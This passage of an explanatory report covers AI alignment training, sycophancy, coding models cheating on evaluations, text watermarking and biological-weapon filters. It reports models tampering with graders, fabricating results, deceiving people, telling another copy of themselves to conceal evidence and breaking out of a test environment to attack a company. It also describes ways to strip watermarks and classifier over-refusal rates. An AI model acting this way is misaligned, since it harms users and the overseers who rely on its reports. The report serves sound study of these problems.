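where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, credits such methods with making alignment more practical, but criticises DPO for ignoring prior knowledge about how good the answers are. Another method, KTO, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, and ORPO combines imitation and preference training in one stage.

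The simpler methods don't all produce equally safe models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) applied four of them to the same 7-billion-parameter model. The versions trained with PPO and DPO were the safest. The ORPO version was the least safe, and its safety fell sharply on kinds of request that were not in its training data. A larger language model judged safety, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time. The tested model was old, so the ranking may not hold for current systems, but a developer who chooses a method for its convenience could lose safety without noticing.

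Human approval has also become one of several sources of reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT with rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers, for following its published rules on behaviour, and for answers that users like. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that, for coding and similar skills, developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program grades the answer. RLVR is cheap because a program can check millions of answers, but it rewards only what a program can check.

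### Following instructions and being safe

InstructGPT followed instructions well, including harmful ones. Its developers called its compliance with harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, but they had chosen to allow it, partly because whether an output is harmful depends on how it is used. Someone building a filter for abusive messages, for example, may need examples of abuse.

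Anthropic collected separate data to train its assistant to refuse harmful requests. Bai and colleagues used two sets of conversations. In one, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the most helpful reply to a request for a bank robbery plan is a good plan, which is also harmful. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Reward models trained on both sets learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the conflict between the two goals affected larger models less. A developer that wants its model to refuse harmful requests must therefore choose to collect data for that purpose.

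Li and colleagues studied how training on general preference data alone affects safety. They trained four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public dataset, first by imitation and then with either PPO or DPO. They tested the models before and after each stage. The table gives the average changes from start to finish.

| Quality | Test | Change |
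|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognise 983 described acts as wrong | 31% better |
| Stereotypical bias | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% more bias |
| Truthfulness | Choose the right answer to 817 questions | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Keep personal details that the user has asked it to protect | 12% more leakage |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 openings likely to draw out abuse | No clear change |

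In the ethics test, the share of wrong acts that the models failed to recognise fell from 57% to about 39%. But every act in the test was wrong, so a model that condemned everything would have scored perfectly. The test can't show whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong or just more likely to condemn any act.

Bias rose because the models became more agreeable. They agreed with fewer than 40% of the stereotyped statements before training and more than 80% afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpful answers taught the models to go along with users' claims. Most of this change and of the loss of truthfulness came from the imitation stage, whereas the leaks of private information came mainly from PPO and DPO. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *AI Alignment*, a summary for business leaders, attributes all of these changes to RLHF without separating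 the stages.

RLHF probably doesn't make large models less truthful. Li and colleagues expected the same trends at larger sizes, because earlier research had found that bigger models were not inherently more trustworthy. But Bai and colleagues, who had trained on similar data, found that RLHF improved large models' scores on a multiple-choice version of the same truthfulness test, and that the gains grew with model size. InstructGPT had also become more truthful. The evidence on bias is less encouraging, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic found that RLHF removed it even in their largest models.

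### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

The cause was partly a reward that the update added, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

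Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's own rules discouraged flattery, but the company had no test for it that could block a release. The other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions and later called that decision wrong.

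By Sunday 27 April, the company was changing the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for flattery, to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing even when user trials look good.

### Coding models that cheat on tests

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines cheating as improving a test score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. Models were already doing this in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes altered the programs that graded them, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). On some tasks where the model could see the scoring program, it cheated in every attempt.

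By June 2026, the problem was bad enough to spoil one of the best-known measures of AI progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

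The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's result and below Claude Mythos's. METR also said that the wording of a task and the instructions around it can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR wrote that this review did not change its conclusions.

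*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6 Sol with a record score on a coding benchmark, while acknowledging in its safety documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated results.

Other developers' models also cheat. In cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of attempts for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, make a large difference. It treated its figures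 as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

Two later tests produced very different rates.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, cybersecurity | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| CheatBench, September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, 48.2% | Grok 4.6, 81.5% |
| Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

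The Center for AI Safety built CheatBench to tempt models to cheat. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that each very difficult task came with a hidden file containing the answer. Nothing explicitly told the model not to use the file, so some people would not count opening it as cheating. But after seven failed attempts at designing a protein, one Anthropic model wrote in its log that it shouldn't look at or copy another agent's results, and then opened them.

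Gray Swan, an AI security company, reported the figures in the last row from 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself and keeps control over their conclusions. It also develops tests with Nvidia, whose models were among the worst performers in this test. The three tests used different tasks, so the fall from 48.2% to 0.8% in OpenAI's Astra models can't be read as an improvement of that size. Within Gray Swan's test, several companies' models have much lower rates than others of similar ability, which shows that developers can reduce the behaviour.

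### Why the cheating arose

RLHF trains a model to get a high score from a reward model that imitates human judgments, while RLVR uses a grading program instead. Neither score captures everything that matters. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research nonprofit Palisade Research, blamed the reliance on appearances. "We reward them on the basis of what looks good to us," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*.

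Automatic grading seems to be the more direct cause in coding models. Some RLVR tasks are faulty or impossible, so a model can earn the reward only by tricking the grader. To study this, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on tests but was no worse than the normal version when a user asked for help with terrorism or urged it to escape its controls. The researchers could get it to do those things too by telling it that a grader would score its response and making the grader visible.

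In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Ordinary RLHF only partly fixed this. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reported that the model then behaved well in conversation but still badly in programming. The human feedback came from chats, so it mainly trained the model's behavior in chats.

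Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better. This greatly reduced the spread from cheating to deception and sabotage, whereas strict warnings against cheating increased it. One explanation is that a model with permission to exploit a test doesn't learn to treat itself as a rule-breaker. Anthropic has adopted the technique, which requires only a few lines of text, but it does more to limit the consequences of cheating than to prevent cheating.

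### Whether customers' demand repairs the faults

Customers dislike both flattery and cheating once they notice them. The history of these faults only partly supports the idea that companies will therefore remove them to protect sales, without outside attention.

Customers helped to create the flattery by pressing thumbs-up and by approving of the update in trials. Someone can enjoy a single flattering reply and still object to a product that always flatters. The complaints came only after the update had reached everyone, when people could compare their conversations and see how far the flattery went. OpenAI then acted within days, so customer demand first encouraged the fault and later led to its repair.

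OpenAI could also undo the change easily, because the previous version was still available and the company would lose only the update's other improvements. Milder flattery would not produce the same reaction, since users may give high ratings to a model that agrees with them slightly too often and have no reason to complain. Li and colleagues' results on stereotypes suggest that ordinary preference data can produce this kind of agreeableness without anyone at the company deciding to please users.

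Cheating in coding models has lasted much longer. It appeared in 2025, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had similar rates in the AI Security Institute's tests. Customers who receive code that passes its tests may not learn for weeks that it doesn't work, and even then may not know whether the model cheated or made a mistake. Asking the model is not much help, since the institute found that models did not reliably disclose what they had done and described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

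Developers also have less to gain from fixing the fault quickly. Cheating can raise a model's score on the public benchmarks that customers compare, although a careful evaluator such as METR will count it against the model. Developers cannot return to an earlier version without giving up the coding ability that customers pay for. Their remaining options are to repair the training tasks, monitor models more closely and test for cheating, all of which take time and computing power.

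Developers have some commercial reasons to act. A model that cheats in training learns less about real programming, and businesses won't trust important work to a model that fakes its results. These reasons may explain some of the low rates in Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI had other reasons by then. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment while working on a cybersecurity problem and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack harmed a company that had not bought the product and brought OpenAI bad publicity. Gray Swan's figures don't show how much customer demand and the attack each contributed to the low rates.

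Even a low rate of detected cheating is ambiguous, because the model may be cheating less or hiding it better. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI shared an incident with METR in which Sol had tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If customers complain only about the cheating they see, a developer has more incentive to remove visible cheating than to remove all cheating.

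### Training for beneficial traits

OpenAI has tried to use reinforcement learning to improve behaviour more broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, admitting uncertainty, accepting correction and concern for human welfare. For example, a user might push the model to overstate a scientific result. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement training and compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point with the same computing power.

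The model with the new material did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, flattery and cheating for rewards. Training on health conversations alone also improved its behaviour outside health. When the team left health and science out of the material, the model still improved on health questions graded using rules written by doctors. Prompts telling it to play a harmful character affected it less, but it remained just as responsive to prompts for helpful health advice.

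The team also tried to corrupt the model by training it on bad medical advice. The model resisted much better than a comparison model, especially on behaviour outside medicine. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement training, so the researchers acknowledge that the resistance may come partly from reinforcement learning in general. They call the work an early proof of concept. The company was also evaluating its own method, and nine of the 53 tests showed no improvement.

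This looks like another bundled fix. The extra material is a small part of training that a developer would do anyway, and better health answers are valuable to a company that answers health questions for hundreds of millions of people. The larger commercial question is whether the method reduces cheating in long programming tasks without making the model worse at programming, which can't be determined from conversations. OpenAI's models had scored higher on these traits with each generation from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Jagadeesh and colleagues published their results on 18 June 2026. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners, and METR reported its record rate of cheating.

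## Watermarks in AI-written text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a developer check whether its model probably wrote a passage. Unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback, it gives customers nothing they would notice. It helps teachers, editors and readers, and some customers would prefer that nobody could check. OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT by about 2023 but did not announce that it would use one until October 2026, after EU law had begun to require it. Google built a similar watermark into its Gemini models before any law required it to.

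### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random, so more probable tokens come up more often. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". An ordinary model chooses using an arbitrary random number, while a watermarked model computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match it more often than expected by chance.

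John Kirchenbauer of the University of Maryland and his colleagues developed one of the simplest methods. Before choosing each word, the program randomly marks part of the vocabulary as "green" and makes those words slightly more likely. The detector repeats the marking and counts the green words, so it doesn't need access to the model.

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green each time, and that the watermark raises the share of green words in the text from 50% to 70%. In 200 words of ordinary text, the number of green words averages 100, with a standard deviation of

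√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07

A watermarked passage averages 140 green words, 5.7 standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. Ordinary text would contain at least that many about once in 130 million passages. A detector can use a much lower threshold of 117 green words and wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary text.

Editing weakens the pattern beyond the changed words themselves. The sorting depends on the preceding words, so replacing one word also scrambles the count for the words after it. The table shows the effect of replacing a quarter of the words in the same passage at random.

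| 200-word passage | Average number of green words | Chance of as many in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked, unedited | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| A quarter replaced, sorting depends on one preceding word | 123 | 1 in 1,400 |
| A quarter replaced, sorting depends on four preceding words | 110 | 1 in 11 |

In the last row, the average passage is shorter than the 117-word threshold, so it goes undetected. Developers may still prefer to base the watermark on several preceding words, because this makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out.

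Making green words likelier also changes what the model writes, which could lower its quality. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised a method in autumn 2022 that avoids this. For each candidate word, the key and the preceding words generate a number r between 0 and 1. The program picks the word with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for that word. If "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, its value is 0.31. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7, its value is 0.41, so the program picks "overcast". But r changes with the preceding words, and over many sentences "grey" still wins 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

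The detector recalculates r for each word in a passage. In ordinary text, r averages 0.5. In watermarked text, a word that had probability p averages 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a word with a 50% chance and 0.5 for a word that was certain. Completely predictable text therefore carries no signal. For example, the model has only one sensible choice after "2 + 2 =". Anthropic expects a weaker watermark in computer code than in most prose. Aaronson is more optimistic about code in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, since programmers can choose variable names freely and solve most small problems in several ways.

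Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, follows the same principle. It draws several candidate words and uses scores from the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Anthropic uses a version of it.

### OpenAI's unreleased detector

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the method at OpenAI. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had argued about the project for roughly two years and that the method had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one insider told the newspaper, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

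The Journal also reported that the tool was up to 99.9% effective. OpenAI's earlier detector had no key and judged text by its style. According to Information Age, it identified only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it after six months.

In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed both the public and ChatGPT users about detecting AI-written text. In the worldwide public survey, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Willison (2024). But almost 30% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

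These answers were about intentions, and people may overstate how much a hidden pattern would change their habits. Even so, if 30% of users had each cut their use by a fifth, total use would have fallen by 6%. In the adoption rule, the watermark brought almost no private gain, and its cost c was mostly lost customers. That cost also depended on what other companies did, because part of the users' complaint was that they could go elsewhere.

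OpenAI gave its reasons publicly in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), on the day the Journal's article appeared. It said the watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but that users could defeat it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI did not mention lost customers.

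OpenAI's second concern was fairness. Its research suggested that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. The company also warned that even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms across a very large volume of text. Meanwhile, it was prioritising the marking of images, video and audio, which it considered riskier.

Aaronson says instead that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a model without one. He has a personal interest in his own invention, but he was there, and the survey shows the company had investigated this risk. The technical objections were also real, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the same decision.

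### Why Google went ahead

Writing quality can't explain why Google chose differently, because watermarking had a negligible effect on it for both companies. When Google used a model watermarked with SynthID-Text for a portion of Gemini's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for the ordinary model. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and ordinary answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

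Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can miss faults, as OpenAI found when an update made its model flatter users. They are more convincing for watermarks, because there is also a mathematical reason to expect no change. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests, and OpenAI reports none on capability, speed or how responses read. All these results come from companies testing their own products.

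Google's restrictions on detection probably mattered more. Aaronson notes that Google put the watermark in all its Gemini text models but heavily restricted who could check for it, so his academic colleagues could not use it to identify students' AI-written essays. A user loses little from a watermark that their teacher or employer can't read. Google therefore avoided most of the harm that OpenAI feared, but outsiders got little of the benefit. Google did release the software, which lets other developers add the same kind of watermark to their own models with their own keys.

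OpenAI also had more to lose than Google. ChatGPT was its main product, so a 6% fall in use would have been a serious loss. Google earned most of its money from advertising, and Gemini was a small part of its business. A search company may also benefit from recognising its own models' text on websites. The public evidence doesn't show how much weight Google's managers gave to either consideration.

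Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the problem by requiring every developer to add a watermark, but its law covered only audiovisual content.

### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the marking duty still took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, providers already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

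A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can comply. Search Engine Journal reports that it had about 190 signatories by the end of July, and that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the section on marking and detection. The code doesn't require watermarks on outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words. The three developers with the best-documented text watermarks differ in where they use them and who can check for them.

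| Developer | Text watermark | Where it applies | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text, in use before the duty began | All Gemini text models | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, on new models from August 2026 and on older ones by December | Worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and educational bodies |
| OpenAI | Its own system, textGrain, announced in October 2026 | On by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; optional for software developers elsewhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

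Anthropic applies its watermark everywhere because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists an exception for six older models. Their text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model chooses words.

Some customers object. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office that uses Claude only to tidy, translate or format its own draft could end up with an AI signature on it. Anthropic replies that the watermark can attach only to words that Claude chooses, so a light proofread may leave too little to detect. A translation, however, carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

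John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, doubted that anyone could encode a signal in a text's words without affecting its meaning. Aaronson answered that the model already chooses at random among acceptable words, and that readers can't distinguish one source of randomness from another. Aaronson is right about his own method and SynthID-Text, but Gruber's worry partly applies to methods that make certain words more likely, such as Kirchenbauer's. A developer that watermarks its text can still lose customers who share Gruber's view, even if they are mistaken.

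### Whether the law changed OpenAI's mind

OpenAI declined for years to watermark text, and the timing of its change strongly suggests that the EU AI Act prompted it. The company began attaching signed labels to images in early 2024, added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and extended the watermarks to audio in July. In an October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was expanding the work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

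OpenAI has a working watermark that it could turn on everywhere, but it makes it the default only where the law applies, which is stronger evidence. Seat belt laws also changed behaviour mainly in the places that passed them.

Anthropic gives the same reason for its own watermark. It announced the change in its help centre rather than as a product launch, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg takes as a sign that the company was meeting a legal obligation. Aaronson, who had not expected his idea to be widely used, thanked the EU in his account of the change.

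The duty affected both sides of the adoption rule. The possible fine raised p, the penalties a company expects to avoid. The duty also lowered c, the cost of watermarking, because European customers who dislike watermarks can no longer switch to another large developer that lawfully omits them. A company can lower c further by watermarking by default only in the EU. If a company earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe and the watermark cost it 6% of that, it would lose 1.5% of its worldwide revenue, half the maximum fine.

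Outside the EU, Google and Anthropic mark their text, while ChatGPT by default does not. OpenAI's leaders once feared competition from unmarked rivals, and OpenAI is now such a rival. Customers who want undetectable text can switch to ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep that default.

### The case that watermarks are too weak

OpenAI can still argue that it was right to hold back because the protection is poor, whatever its drawbacks. Its textGrain results partly support this. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector identified about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens in some tests. Detection was much worse for mathematics and recipes.

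Editing reduced detection more. On 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. Changing one word can disturb the signal at several positions, as Desmarais explains in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. These figures are hard to reconcile with the company's 2024 statement that its watermark withstood paraphrasing, although the company may have been describing a different system or longer texts.

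Such error rates matter when someone uses the detector to accuse people. Suppose a university checks 10,000 short answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 1,000. With a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the detector correctly flags 950 answers and wrongly flags 90, so about one accusation in 12 is false. If every student who used ChatGPT had replaced a quarter of the words, it would correctly flag only 170, and about a third of the accusations would be false. Longer essays would allow a stricter threshold and fewer mistakes.

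Determined users can avoid detection entirely. They can paraphrase the text with a model that has no watermark, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the watermark because they control how the model chooses words. Aaronson also cites a theoretical result that suggests no text watermark can be foolproof.

The main reply is that most people won't bother to evade a watermark. Brookings, the American research institute, argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content from popular models. It expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. On this view, they would help a teacher whose students paste in ChatGPT's answer, or a website estimating how many of its reviews are AI-written, but would do little against a professional disinformation campaign.

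OpenAI attached signed labels to images even though it acknowledged from the start that people could remove them. The labels disappear when someone takes a screenshot, and OpenAI later added a watermark as well. The weakness of text watermarks therefore doesn't fully explain why it treated text differently. Its argument that images and audio posed greater risks offers some explanation, and so does the survey, since many more people probably want to pass off an AI-written essay as their own than an AI-made picture.

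The concern about people writing in a second language is more serious, but withholding the watermark doesn't remove it. Without a watermark, teachers turn to detectors that judge style. Aaronson sends his colleagues to one called Pangram. A style detector might mistake a person's formulaic prose for a machine's. A watermark detector looks only for the key's pattern, so an unusual style should not trigger it. The watermark does expose someone who wrote an essay in Polish and had ChatGPT translate it. The harm to that person depends on whether a school treats the result as proof of cheating, and developers can influence this by explaining that the watermark doesn't show who had the ideas.

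A watermark's weakness is therefore a good reason to limit what people infer from it, and perhaps to open the detector gradually, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing. But watermarks cost so little to run that weakness is a poorer reason to go without one. That could change if independent tests show that ordinary editing usually removes the signal. OpenAI says textGrain matched or outperformed SynthID-Text, but nobody outside the company had confirmed this when Desmarais wrote in November, and two of the research groups with access had not yet begun their evaluations. The Act sets no minimum detection rate, so it is unclear how weak a watermark regulators will accept.

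## Filters against help with biological weapons

Like a watermark, a filter against biological weapons gives customers no benefit they would notice, and it occasionally refuses a harmless question. It mostly protects other people, including those who have never used an AI model. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people who work on biological risks fear that AI could make it easier to carry out attacks like that of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI began using these filters within two months of each other in 2025, when no law required them.

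### How the filters work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around this training. A classifier is a separate model that only sorts text into allowed and forbidden. In Anthropic's first system, one classifier checked each request and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it, so the system could stop the answer partway.

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's summary, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many sample requests and answers of each kind, and the team translates and rewords them so that the classifier doesn't depend on particular phrases. To change what the filter blocks, the team edits the list, generates new samples and retrains the classifier.

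Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden chemical weapons information. Claude alone stopped 14% of them, and Claude with the classifiers stopped over 95%. Anthropic still expects a few determined users to get past the filters.

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting blocks more dangerous requests and more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set their prototype so strictly that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too many refusals for a commercial product.

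Dangerous requests are rare, so even a good filter blocks mostly harmless ones. If 10 requests in every million come from someone seeking a weapon, a filter that blocks 95% of those and 0.05% of the rest will block nine or ten dangerous requests and about 500 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

### What a million requests a day would cost

A filter adds computing to every request, and its refusals annoy customers. It also drives away some scientists, whose ordinary work resembles what it is built to detect. Anthropic has published figures for the added computing and the refusals. The table applies them to a service that handles a million requests a day, at a hypothetical computing cost of one cent each.

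| | First version, January 2025 | Cheaper version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| The same, in additional requests answered | 237,000 a day | 10,000 a day |
| Added computing bill | $2,370 a day | $100 a day |
| Added refusals | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of requests |
| Requests refused | 3,800 a day | 500 a day |

The yearly computing bill would fall from about $865,000 to $36,500. The percentages come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the underlying research papers qualify them in several ways.

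The first version's figures are for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.38-point rise in refusals was only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it was not statistically significant. A similar filter with wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of traffic, or 17,400 requests a day. The January 2025 figure therefore understates how much a broad filter would have increased refusals at the time.

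*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long shadow deployment in which the 2026 version of the filter ran alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The 0.05% figure counts all the requests the filter flagged, including any dangerous ones. Anthropic's announcement describes these as refusals of harmless requests, which makes the filter look very slightly worse than it was. The 1% computing figure is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4, an expensive model, and would probably be higher on a cheaper one.

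### How the cost fell

Cunningham and colleagues began by replacing the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. It gave better protection but needed half as much computing again. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one, which cost a third as much to run, checked everything and passed on only the suspicious tenth. Compared with running the larger classifier on all traffic, the cost was

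1/3 + (0.1 × 1) = 0.43

so the pair did the job for less than half the price. Newer models and faster software increased the saving.

The last step made the first check almost free. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A probe is a simple formula that turns them into a probability of harm:

σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations for one token, w and b are learned from examples, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. In training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one alarming word would not be enough to mark a whole conversation as harmful. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

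In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It refuses 500 out of every million requests.

| System | Computing, compared with the previous generation | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 730 |
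| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 380 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 360 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 500 |

The final system refuses more requests than the one before it. Anthropic accepted this because it needs an eighth of the computing. Testers also found the final system harder to defeat.

The table also shows that most of the fall in refusals came before the 2026 version. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the previous generation had already reached 0.073%. The 2026 version mainly reduced the amount of computing the filter needs.

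Testing the filters also costs money, though not much. Anthropic paid outside testers $95,000 in its first programme and $55,000 in a public challenge in February 2025.

### Scientists who go elsewhere

The refusals average 0.05% of requests, but they fall mostly on a few customers. If biology questions made up 1% of requests and every refusal fell on them, the filter would block one biology question in 20. Sharma and colleagues found that the first version's added refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

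The filters restricted users much more in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic judged that the model could give malicious users significant help in biology that they could not find elsewhere, so at launch it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months while the company refined the filter.

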